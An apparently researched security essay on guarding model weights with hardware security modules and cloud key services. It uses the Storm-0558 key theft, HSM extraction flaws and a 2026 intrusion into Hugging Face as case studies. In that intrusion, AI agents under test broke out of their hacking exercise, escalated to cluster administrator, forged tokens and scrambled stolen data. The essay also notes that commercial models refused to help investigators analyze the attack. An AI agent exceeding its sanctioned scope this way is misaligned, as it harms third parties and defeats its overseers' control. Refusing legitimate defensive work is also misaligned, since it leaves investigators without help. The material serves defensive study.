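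Attackers can also get credentials without breaking into a company's servers directly. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that routes requests to different AI models. The malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the security firm Hudson Rock later obtained 153 GB of files stolen through the attack and traced 118,829 sets of data from automated build servers to 2,488 corporate domains. The data included AWS secret keys.

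Owners are often slow to cancel credentials after they leak. Truffle Security tested 10,616 AWS key pairs that had appeared in public sources and found that 88 percent still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. The largest single source was public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that 768 of the working keys gave full control of corporate accounts, and that 526 of those were "root keys". AWS root keys are credentials of the account's owner and are unrelated to the root key in an HSM.

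These figures come mostly from companies that sell security services, and they do not show what share of all servers lose their credentials. They are fairly good evidence that the thefts happened, since several of the researchers worked from the attackers' own files, but much weaker evidence of what the thieves went on to open. CloudSEK, which also studied files from the LiteLLM attack, stressed that its count of nearly 2,500 organizations measured exposure, not confirmed breaches.

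## Microsoft, 2023: what happens when the key itself is stolen

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of senior US officials by forging login tokens for Microsoft's mail service. The group had a copy of one of Microsoft's private signing keys, so it could sign the tokens on its own computers. The intruders at Adobe had to send each file to Adobe's signing service because the key stayed in the HSM.

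The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. For this review, the Board interviewed 20 organizations, and Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558. According to the Board, the group has ties to the Chinese government and has been active since about 2000.

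### Forged login tokens

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a short statement of who the person is, and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox. In 2023 the server did not check whether the identity system had issued the token, so anyone who held the private key could create a valid token for any user without a password.

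Microsoft had issued the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses. It replaced consumer keys rarely and by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether because the manual process had contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed doing so, and it had no system to alert staff to old signing keys.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a key meant only for consumer accounts opened business mailboxes. In September 2018 the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts at a single address, and each application had to check that a key matched the type of account. Microsoft's code library verified the signature but not this match. The developers who moved the mail system to the shared address in 2022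 assumed that the library did both checks, so the mail servers accepted requests for business mail signed with a consumer key.

With the key and the flaw, the group could access essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it compromised 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

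Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to avoid detection. The security firm Wiz concluded that the key could have signed tokens for many other kinds of applications, though Microsoft was confident the group had used it only against Exchange Online.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, a month after the first known access on 15 May. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had spent three years writing rules to flag unusual entries. On 16 June, one of these rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

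Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same log. Microsoft switched it on for them after the discovery, but it could not supply records from before that date.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it found that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and that its identity system had not issued them. Meanwhile, the thefts continued. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the group had taken the department's data on 21 June, five days after the State Department's call.

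The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for Microsoft's discovery, and does not explain the order. After the invalidation, the group tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned almost immediately to phishing. Microsoft could also treat any further use of the key as hostile, which helped it identify the victims. Microsoft (2023) disclosed the intrusion on 11 July.

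### An unexplained theft

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating and did not know how or when the group had stolen the key.

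In September 2023 Microsoft had said that its consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. A bug left the key in the snapshot, staff moved the file to a debugging system on the corporate network, and Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could read it. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but it called this the most probable route.

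In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that an operational error had let the key out of the secure signing environment and that the group had reached it through a compromised engineer's account. The group broke into an engineer's account in 2021. The engineer had joined Microsoft through its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, and the group had probably compromised the engineer's laptop before the purchase. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key.

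Microsoft knew by November 2023 that its published explanation was inaccurate, and the Board criticized it for leaving the error in place for months. Customers needed to know that Microsoft had not established how the key was stolen, because it could not rule out that the same route was still open or that the group had taken other keys.

Neither account states where Microsoft stored the 2016 key, but the crash-dump theory makes sense only if the signing program held the key in its own memory, which HSMs are designed to avoid. The Board found that Microsoft had not sufficiently protected the key material. It recommended isolated key storage, with dedicated HSMs where feasible. It said traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales, but still advised providers in those cases to isolate the keys and release them as little as possible.

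### Moving the keys into hardware

In November 2023 Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned to keep its signing keys in HSMs and use them on "confidential computing" machines, whose hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while programs work on it. Like enclaves, these machines are meant to keep the host's software from reading the data inside them.

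The company did this in stages:

- About September 2024, it finished changing its consumer and business identity systems to generate, store and automatically replace their signing keys in its own managed HSM service (TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes the announcement).
- By April 2025 it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for business accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).
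- By its progress report of November 2025, it had moved about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign tokens for business accounts (Microsoft).

Charlie Bell, who led security at Microsoft, said that each of these improvements helps against the methods that "we suspect the actor used". The word "suspect" is needed because the route of the theft is unknown, so nobody can show that a change would have blocked it. Still, an HSM and a confidential virtual machine together cover more than either would alone. The HSM protects the key from crash dumps, and the confidential virtual machine makes it harder for an intruder on the host to tamper with the program that requests signatures.

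Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that attackers blocked on one path move to another, and that they now use frontier AI models to find and combine vulnerabilities. If attackers can't copy a signing key, their obvious next target is a program with permission to use it.

### Cutting off access

Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, assume that an attacker who can only send requests to an HSM can still decrypt or sign anything the HSM's keys allow. They write that the hardware's only extra protection is that the attacker cannot copy the keys and use them elsewhere.

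Their example is a certificate authority. If intruders get temporary access to the authority's HSM, they can create false certificates, which the authority can revoke once it has shut the intruders out. If they copy the private key, the authority has to revoke the key, and every certificate ever signed with it becomes invalid.

Stolen model weights can't be revoked, so the benefit is narrower, but it can still be large. Suppose a developer encrypts 40 checkpoints under one root key, and an intruder copies all the files and wrapped data keys. The intruder then uses a stolen credential to unwrap three of the data keys before the developer cancels the credential. The intruder can decrypt those three models but not the other 37. If the intruder had copied the root key instead, they could decrypt all 40, along with any later checkpoints they copied that were encrypted under the same key.

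The outcome depends on how long the intruder has, since a script could probably request all 40 data keys within seconds.

A stolen root key also stays useful for much longer than a stolen signing key. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, mail servers would have rejected the group's signatures in 2023, no matter when it stole the key. But retiring a root key doesn't protect files that someone has already copied. An intruder could copy encrypted checkpoints this year and decrypt them if someone steals the root key three years from now. The models might be out of date by then, but their weights would still work.

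If the key cannot leave the HSM, the developer can end that risk by destroying the key. Nobody, including the developer, can then open the old wrapped data keys, so the developer must first re-encrypt any checkpoint worth keeping. This works only if no other copy of the root key exists, which is difficult to establish for a key that has ever been in ordinary memory.

### A record of each use

Storm-0558 left no record in Microsoft's signing system because it never used that system. But its forged tokens were useful only when sent to a Microsoft server, and using them left evidence in the mailbox log. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, US investigators who recreated the intrusion concluded that the group could not have avoided creating entries in that log.

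Decrypting stolen weights involves no such server, so a thief with the files and a copy of the root key can work entirely offline. The only trace might be a record of the files being copied from storage, if anyone logged it. When the root key is in an HSM, decrypting each checkpoint takes at least one request to a device the developer controls, and a cloud KMS logs such requests.

The log is useful only if someone can tell a theft from a normal start. Google told the Board that it now guards against forged tokens by relying, as far as possible, on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so that it can reject any token it has no record of. A developer could similarly have the system that launches model servers record each launch, and then look for unwrap requests that match no launch. This check would miss an intruder on a server that had just started, but it would catch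 a credential used from somewhere else, or on a server that had been running for weeks and had no reason to load the model again.

Logs also have to be kept for years. Microsoft could not check its 2021 theory because it had deleted the logs. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to their private keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggests keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. That is a sensible standard for a root key too, since the owner of stolen weights may first learn of the theft when a copy of the model appears in public.

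### Stolen disks, backups and insiders

An HSM helps most against offline theft. Disks leave data centers for repair or disposal, and companies send backups to other sites, where they may sit for years with weaker security than the original system. A thief who takes a disk or backup with encrypted checkpoints also gets the wrapped data keys, but can't use either without a request to the HSM. If the root key were an ordinary file, it could easily end up in a backup of the machine that held it, and a thief with both backups could decrypt the weights without connecting to the developer's network.

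The same protection applies to employees. If the developer encrypts checkpoints before upload, storage administrators, technicians who replace disks, and backup jobs don't need permission to use the root key. An insider without that permission can then steal a usable checkpoint only with the help of a colleague or credential that has it. An HSM that generates the key internally also helps against an insider who is present when the key is created, one of the possibilities Microsoft investigated, because nobody in the room sees the key.

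One gap is that backups of a model server may include the credential that the server uses to request unwraps. Temporary credentials, such as those from a cloud metadata service, are safer because they will probably have expired before a thief reads the backup, whereas a password in a configuration file may still work.

The other gap is the server's memory, which holds the plaintext data key during loading and the weights afterward. If the program crashes and saves a memory snapshot, either could end up on a debugging system with much looser access rules. The HSM keeps the root key out of the snapshot but cannot protect the data key or the weights. Microsoft first blamed this kind of accident for the theft of its key. It now prohibits staff from moving such snapshots out of the production environment and has improved the scans that look for keys in its debugging systems. Developers who run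 models would do well to copy both measures and to have their programs erase the data key as soon as they have decrypted the file. The ban on moving snapshots matters more, because a scan for keys would not detect a fragment of the weights.

### An HSM that gave up its keys

These benefits assume that the key cannot get out. In 2019 the security researchers Bedrune and Campana showed that they could extract every secret from a commercial HSM. They presented the work, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, at the Black Hat security conference. They worked for Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, and had found the flaws while assessing products the company used.

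The device, a server card also available as a network appliance, had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the server and can communicate with the card but has no HSM credentials. They found programming errors in how the card handled commands it accepts before anyone logs in. These errors let them run their own code inside the HSM, copy its encrypted storage and the key that protected it, and decrypt everything elsewhere.

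They also found that the card did not properly verify the signature on new firmware, the software that runs inside the device, so an attacker could install a version with a back door. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (2019), the back door survived later updates, and the vendor's products were common in major banks and large cloud providers.

For model weights, this is much worse than a stolen credential. An intruder on a model server connected to such a card could copy the root key even if the server had no permission to use it. The developer, like Microsoft, would then have had a key stolen and might have no record of how it was taken.

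The researchers reported the flaws, and the vendor issued new firmware. They studied one product and didn't claim that others had the same weaknesses, but they cited work on HSM software from 2015 and 2017, including a case in which a vendor had enabled by default a weak operation that let attackers extract keys. They said that laboratories mostly certify HSMs against hardware attacks, and asked how well anyone tests the software. The question is fair for this device, because its certificate covered seals, coatings and intrusion detection, and the attack didn't have to defeat any of them.

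Cloud customers are somewhat better protected against this kind of attack. At AWS, for example, an attacker would probably have to compromise the web-facing host in front of the HSMs before they could send malformed commands to an HSM. Customers who install their own HSM, or rent one that their servers contact directly, lack this layer and depend more on prompt firmware updates.

### Keys that can both wrap and decrypt

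Sometimes an HSM's commands can be used to reveal a key even when the HSM has no programming error. Most HSMs support PKCS#11, a standard set of commands for creating keys and using them to encrypt, decrypt and sign. Owners can mark a key as sensitive, which means nobody can read its value directly. But owners often need to back up a key or copy it to another HSM, so PKCS#11 also lets a program export a key in wrapped form, encrypted under a second key.

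A wrapping key that may also decrypt ordinary data can expose the keys it wraps. Suppose the HSM uses a key *V* to wrap a sensitive key *K* and exports *c* = Encrypt(*V*, *K*). Anyone with permission to decrypt data with *V* can submit *c* as an ordinary message, and the HSM returns *K* in plaintext. The HSM cannot distinguish *c* from other encrypted data, and each step follows its rules. Jolyon Clulow described this attack in 2003, and Focardi and Luccio complain that, as of 2021, the standard's documentation still gave no guidance on preventing it.

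Envelope encryption uses the same operation by design to give a model server its data key. This is acceptable because the data key decrypts only one checkpoint. If the server can extract the root key the same way, it can decrypt every checkpoint protected by that key, on any machine, indefinitely.

Forbidding any key to have both permissions isn't enough to solve the problem, because PKCS#11 lets users change a key's permissions over time, and an HSM can hold two copies of the same key with different permissions. The copies may be in separate devices, so neither device would show a conflict.

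### A configuration with a proof

Focardi and Luccio propose preventing these exports, without changing PKCS#11, by dividing the HSM's users into three roles. Ordinary programs log in as normal users and may issue any command. A key manager, whose credentials never appear on production servers, creates the wrapping keys. A security officer, a role the standard already defines, marks some of those keys as trusted.

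The configuration has five rules:

1. Every sensitive key must be either impossible to export or exportable only under a trusted key.
2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it for that purpose.
3. Trusted keys may wrap keys and import wrapped ones, but may never encrypt or decrypt data, at any time.
4. Nobody can export a trusted key.
5. The HSM must generate each trusted key itself, so that no copy with other permissions exists outside.

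Rule 3 blocks the attack above, because the HSM refuses to decrypt *c* as a message. Rules 4 and 5 stop an attacker from obtaining a second copy of a trusted key with looser permissions than the original. The scheme also requires that only the user who created a key can change its permissions. PKCS#11 does not supply this restriction, but AWS CloudHSM, a service that rents customers their own HSMs, enforces it. Its users can share a key with others, who can then use it but not alter it.

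To test the rules, Focardi and Luccio modeled them in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols and can prove that none exist within its model. Tamarin proved that sensitive keys stay secret for any number of users, keys and sessions, even if the attacker controls every normal user. The modeled attacker is stronger than a real one in some respects. For example, it automatically gets any exportable key that rule 1 doesn't protect.

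The proof is strong evidence about the logic of the commands, but it covers only the core part of PKCS#11 that handles symmetric encryption and the export and import of keys. It also assumes that the key manager and security officer follow the rules and that nobody steals their credentials. Because Tamarin analyzed an abstract model, the proof cannot rule out programming errors like the ones Bedrune and Campana found.

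A developer protecting weights may not need the whole scheme. The root key rarely has to leave the HSM, so the developer can make it non-exportable, which by itself satisfies rule 1. The developer then needs another way to keep a device failure from destroying the root key and access to every checkpoint it protects. Cloud HSM services provide this by copying keys between devices in a cluster without using PKCS#11 commands. Developers who need exportable keys, such as to move them between their own HSMs, have more reason to adopt all five rules.

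In either case the model server should log in as a normal user. Focardi and Luccio say they guarantee nothing about the data once an attacker controls a normal user's account.

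## Hugging Face, 2026: from one compromised worker to cluster administrator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the solutions. They used software flaws to get into one program that processes users' files. In under 13 hours, they had administrator rights on several groups of the company's servers. Once inside, they advanced mostly with valid credentials, each of which helped them reach a more powerful one.

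The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI published its own technical report in August.

### From the worker to the machine

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open the datasets its users upload. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, according to OpenAI. The agents used exposed tokens like these to publish a dataset that made a worker return its own files. These included its environment settings, which contained production secrets. Through a second flaw, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers.

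Hugging Face had therefore given credentials for its production systems to a program that opens strangers' files. An HSM would not have helped much at this point, because a program uses a password or token by sending it to another system, so the secret has to leave the device that stores it.

The workers ran in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines called nodes. Kubernetes is software that spreads containers across the nodes and starts them in units called pods. From inside a worker, the agents requested the credentials of the node's cloud role from its metadata service, as the Capital One intruder had done. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says that by 17:33 UTC on 11 July the agents were using these credentials from outside addresses to list the company's networks and clusters.

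The same credentials let the agents authenticate to the cluster as the node, which had limited permissions. OpenAI describes one agent that could read the details of its own node and pod, but its requests for wider listings and for secrets were denied. Another agent got further because a node is allowed to request tokens for the service accounts (identities that Kubernetes gives to programs) of the software it runs. One of these accounts belonged to a storage driver. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the account's tokens were valid for 24 hours and its role could create pods anywhere in the cluster.

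The agents used that permission to start a pod with access to the node's whole file system, which gave them full control of the node. By 19:53 UTC they were doing this on eleven nodes, with copies that restarted automatically.

The cluster accepted the identities of the node and the storage driver, with good reason. Kubernetes signs service account tokens with its own key. If that key had been in an HSM, the HSM would have signed these tokens too, because the node was authorized to request them. Giving the storage driver a narrower role would have limited the attack more than an HSM.

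### One object with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys for programs in objects called secrets. According to Intelliway, the agents read a single secret at 20:23 UTC that contained 136 production keys. Kubernetes can encrypt secrets in its database under a root key in a KMS, but it decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them, as a storage service does with server-side encryption. This encryption would not have stopped an intruder whose identity had that permission.

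trackr.live traces two of the most useful credentials to this object. One was a key for enrolling new devices in the company's virtual private network (VPN). At 21:23 UTC the agents used it to enroll a compromised node, and early the next morning they enrolled their own outside machines. They made 181 enrollments in all, always with a random machine name and a fresh address. The network trusted whoever held the key. OpenAI says that this access let the agents get round the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories.

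The other credential belonged to a connector, part of the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. Several clusters accepted the same credential. A provisioning error had also put the connector's account in a group called system:masters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. Kubernetes skips its permission checks for members of that group, so they can do anything in the cluster. The agents reached the connector at 22:43 UTC, about five hours after they first used the node's credentials from outside. By Hugging Face's account, they then became administrators of two clusters within one second.

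OpenAI gives a narrower account of this step. It says the credential listed about 54 clusters and other destinations, and that the agents got administrator-equivalent but read-only access to the inventory of one connected cluster. They also created a privileged pod in another. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI refers to administrative access across multiple clusters. The two companies worked from different logs, and their accounts leave the extent of the agents' rights unclear, but the ability to create a privileged pod is serious by itself.

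If the connector had instead proved its identity with a private key in an HSM, the agents could not have copied the key. But by then they controlled many machines inside the network, and one of those machines might well have been allowed to use it. The weakness was in the rights attached to the credential. If each cluster had had its own limited credential, stealing one would have given access to only that cluster.

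A cluster administrator can start a pod under any service account in the cluster. Companies often tie service accounts to cloud roles so that a model server can call the KMS without a stored password. If the servers that load a model run in the cluster, an intruder with administrator rights can start a pod with the servers' role and request the data key that decrypts the weights. The KMS then receives a request from the right principal, and the HSM unwraps the key. The intruder doesn't need to steal the model server's credential, because the cluster issues a new one.

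### A signing key among the secrets

The cluster's secrets also included a private key with which Hugging Face signed identity tokens. Once the agents had a copy, they could make valid tokens themselves, so it did not matter that each one expired quickly. OpenAI says that on 12 July an agent running on another company's cloud service used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

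An HSM would have made the largest difference at this step. The agents could not have copied the key, and Hugging Face could have ended the forgery by cutting off access to its HSM. Adobe did this in 2012, but Microsoft could not in 2023.

Until then, an administrator could still have asked for signatures. The service that issues tokens must have permission to use the key, and someone with administrator rights on its cluster could start a pod with that service's identity.

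A copied key can also help intruders who had nothing to do with the original theft. OpenAI found that the agents had copied the signing key of one of its internal servers, which supplies software packages. They left the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these files and forged a new administrator token. They could create new credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. If the key had been in an HSM, there would have been no copy for them to find.

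### Write access to the code

The last important identity was a GitHub App, an account that lets software work with code repositories on GitHub. noze reports that the app could change code and open pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. On 13 July the agents opened a draft pull request and got Hugging Face's automated build system to run a small test program. Someone, possibly the agents, then closed the request and deleted the branch, and nothing reached production. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private repositories. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorized changes, and its published packages matched their expected contents.

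An HSM can hold the private key that a GitHub App uses to request access tokens, but the tokens themselves have to be used outside it. Anyone who controls the program that requests them can get new ones.

Write access to code may be more dangerous to model weights than it first appears, because the program that loads a model has permission to unwrap the model's data key. If an intruder gets a change into that program and the company deploys it, the intruder's code runs with the same permission, and the HSM cannot detect the change. Requiring a second person to approve each change helps, since the agents had permission only to propose and write code, and a reviewer can inspect what they propose.

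### What is public about key stores and weights

The confirmed damage at Hugging Face was small compared with the access the agents gained. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's finding that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the exercises. They also read an internal database, but network traffic records ruled out bulk copying.

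The agents' narrow aim probably explains much of this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the second report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An intruder looking for private models would have had the same access but copied different files.

None of these accounts reports that an HSM unwrapped a data key for model weights at the agents' request, and Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions neither an HSM nor a KMS. The case is still good evidence of how an intruder can acquire the identities that a key service trusts.

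OpenAI's own systems came closer to it. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described how agents in its research environment took credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts with too many permissions and became cluster administrators. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the statement that they harvested "cluster credentials, including Azure Key Vault". Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud service for storing secrets and cryptographic keys, can keep the keys in HSMs.

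The phrase could mean that the agents got credentials to open the vault or that they took credentials from it. The wording of the written report is more cautious. According to the report, the agents gained access to authentication tokens "associated with" the company's cloud-hosted secrets management service and used the credentials from this episode to create load balancers, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. The report does not specify whether the vault held keys for model weights or whether the agents read anything in it.

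Afterward, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model family involved to restricted storage, removed the other copies it could find and began rekeying the checkpoints. It describes this as part of shutting the models down and does not say that anyone had stolen weights or keys. Rekeying would be a sensible precaution whether or not a theft had occurred, but it would not protect a copy whose data key somebody had already obtained.

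### Signals that nobody connected

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion while it was happening. According to noze, nobody escalated the alerts with the right urgency, and nobody connected them until later. The intruders did most of their work over a weekend. They became administrators late on Saturday evening, and the last recorded action came about 39 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access.

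Elastic (2026), which sells detection software, calls the attack path familiar and says its standard rules already watch for such behaviour. That may be true, but Hugging Face already had tools raising alerts and had difficulty deciding quickly which alerts belonged together.

A system that uses language models to sort security alerts eventually connected them. Hugging Face then used other models to reconstruct the events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused to analyze the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

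Hugging Face also had difficulty finding out what the agents had taken, because they had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. A simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest by working out the scrambling method. Replacing only the credentials that search found would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and staff traced it to a test run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

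### Intrusion at machine speed

The agents carried out 7,677 of their recorded actions on 11 July, an average of about one every 11 seconds. A skilled person could have found and used the same weaknesses. Hugging Face says the difference is in how many paths an attacker can test, how fast they can replace the ones that fail, and how much evidence the defenders must interpret (quoted in Willison, 2026).

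Others have measured similar speeds. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes 27 cases in which attackers used login details an average of eight minutes after malware stole them from people's computers. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* cites a report by Google's threat researchers that one attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that took thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Neither figure concerns servers that load model weights, and the first comes from a small sample, but both suggest that replacing credentials every few hours will often be too slow.

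This is a serious problem for a defence that relies on noticing odd requests, for example in a cloud KMS's log of unwrap calls. Someone or something has to recognize that a request is odd, rule out a false alarm, and cut off the caller. Hugging Face now aims to reach a responder within minutes of a severe alert. If that takes five minutes, an intruder working at the average pace of 11 July will have carried out about 27 actions in the meantime. If each were an unwrap request for a different checkpoint, the intruder would have about 27 data keys before the responder had read the alert.

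Speed also makes an intruder easier to detect, because thousands of actions leave thousands of traces. Hugging Face found its intruders within about two and a half days of their entry, far sooner than Adobe or Capital One learned of theirs. That was soon enough to limit the damage to a network, which an intruder needs time to explore, but far too late to protect a secret that an intruder can obtain with one successful request.

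Developers can partly solve this by having software block suspicious unwrap requests without waiting for a person, but a false alarm would prevent a model server from starting, perhaps during a surge in demand. That risk is much smaller for checkpoints that no server is using, such as old versions and unreleased models. A developer could refuse every unattended unwrap of those and put attended ones under two-person control. For a model in daily use, the developer has to prevent the intruder from getting the server's identity.

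### What Hugging Face changed

Most of the changes that Hugging Face announced in its first disclosure make it harder to move from one identity to the next:

- It closed the flaws that let a dataset run code on a worker.
- It removed the agents' access and rebuilt the compromised nodes.
- It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened its admission controls, the rules that decide which pods a cluster will start.
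- It changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

noze adds that the company also blocked pods from reaching the metadata service throughout the cluster. This would have stopped the agents from getting the node's cloud credentials in the way they did. Stricter admission controls could have refused the pod that gave them control of the node, even though the storage driver's account had permission to create it. Both changes work before the intruder gets an answer, so they don't depend on anybody reading an alert in time.

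Replacing the connector's credential makes the stolen copy useless, but a replacement with the same rights would give the next thief the same access. noze advises companies to find out which of their accounts belong to system:masters and why, and to check whether a compromised program could read the keys that sign their tokens.

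## AWS KMS: who can have a key used

A provisioning error at Hugging Face gave one program's account administrator rights over whole clusters. Permissions on a root key can go wrong in the same way, and they are harder to check because AWS KMS accepts them from several places. A principal may get access from the key policy, an IAM policy elsewhere in the AWS account, or a separate permission called a grant. It can also use the key through an AWS service that has access to it, or change the permissions to give itself access.

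### Where AWS checks a request

Customers' requests go first to web-facing hosts, which sit in front of the HSMs. Kevin Lee, a product manager at AWS, explained how the two divide the work in a talk, of which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* gives an automatic transcript. The hosts authenticate and authorize each request and forward it to an HSM only if it needs a cryptographic operation. The HSM receives an encrypted copy of the customer's root key, decrypts it in memory, performs the operation, deletes the key and returns the result. Lee said the HSM has "no concept of tenancy". It keeps no customer's keys permanently, and AWS does not divide the hardware between customers.

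The HSM checks the identity of its caller, which is AWS's own host. AWS's *Internal communication security* describes a session in which the host and the HSM authenticate each other with signatures and agree on a temporary key for their messages. Plaintext data keys return to the host over this session on their way to the customer.

In this published design, a host decides whether to allow a request before the HSM receives it, and the HSM does not evaluate the customer's key policy. The HSM keeps nothing between requests, so it presumably can't count how often someone has used a key, and the hosts would have to enforce any limit on use.

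Customers therefore have to trust AWS's hosts as well as its HSMs. Trail of Bits notes that AWS insiders could in theory interfere there, because the customer's encrypted connection ends outside the HSM. Moving the policy check into the HSM would help against a corrupt host but not against a thief with a model server's credential, because the same policy would still allow requests made with that credential.

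According to AWS's *Encrypting Data-at-Rest and Data-in-Transit*, an unauthorized user cannot make KMS use somebody else's key. That may well be true, but a caller counts as authorized if they have a valid credential and some rule admits them. KMS handles over 30 billion requests an hour, according to Lee, so nobody at AWS will check whether a particular caller should have been admitted.

### The key policy and the account-root statement

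Every root key has exactly one key policy. According to AWS, no principal, not even the key's creator, has access to a key unless a key policy, an IAM policy or a grant allows it and nothing denies it.

The simplest way to give access is to name a role in the key policy and list the operations it may perform. If the role and the key are in the same AWS account, the key policy alone can define all access, according to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*. A caller in another account also needs an IAM policy in that account that allows the call.

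IAM policies, which administrators attach to users and roles, can grant access to a key only if its key policy allows it, as the default key policy does. When a program creates a key without supplying a policy, AWS writes one with a single statement that allows the whole AWS account to perform every KMS operation. Engineers often call this the account-root statement because the account's identifier in it ends in "root". It has nothing to do with the root key, and it covers more than the account's root user (the owner's login). AWS's *Examining the key policy* warns that users and roles might have access to a key even if the policy doesn't list them.

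AWS's *Default key policy* explains that the statement doesn't give any user or role permission by itself, but lets the account's administrators grant it through IAM policies. Many companies have administrator roles whose IAM policies allow every action on every resource, and each of those roles can decrypt with any key whose policy includes the statement. A role with permission to decrypt with all keys can do the same, even if whoever wrote its IAM policy was thinking of only one key.

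An engineer may have a good reason to keep the statement. The account's owner has no automatic rights to a key, so if the key policy admits only one user and somebody deletes that user, nobody can manage the key until AWS Support restores access. The engineer could reasonably worry more about losing control of a checkpoint's key than about an extra administrator being able to use it.

A multi-Region root key has a copy in each of its regions, and each copy has its own key policy. Any copy can unwrap the same data keys, so an auditor who reads only the main copy's policy could miss a looser one in another region.

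### Grants and AWS services

A grant allows one principal, which can belong to a different company, to perform specified operations with one root key. Grants do not appear in the key policy or in the principal's IAM policies, so an auditor has to list them separately. A single key can have up to 50,000 grants.

According to AWS, a principal that a policy allows to create grants can grant any operation that grants cover, including Decrypt, even if it lacks permission to perform that operation itself. AWS compares this to the right to set the key policy. Owners can limit the right to create grants with conditions.

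AWS services rely on grants to use a customer's key in the background. When a server attaches an encrypted disk, for example, a grant lets Amazon's server and disk services ask KMS to unwrap the disk's data key. The policy that the AWS web console writes allows every "key user" to have grants created for any AWS service that uses them, although the customer can restrict this to particular services. S3 can also have data keys unwrapped when a program requests a file. A thief who never contacts KMS may therefore get plaintext from a service, unless the owner has set conditions on what the service may decrypt and for whom.

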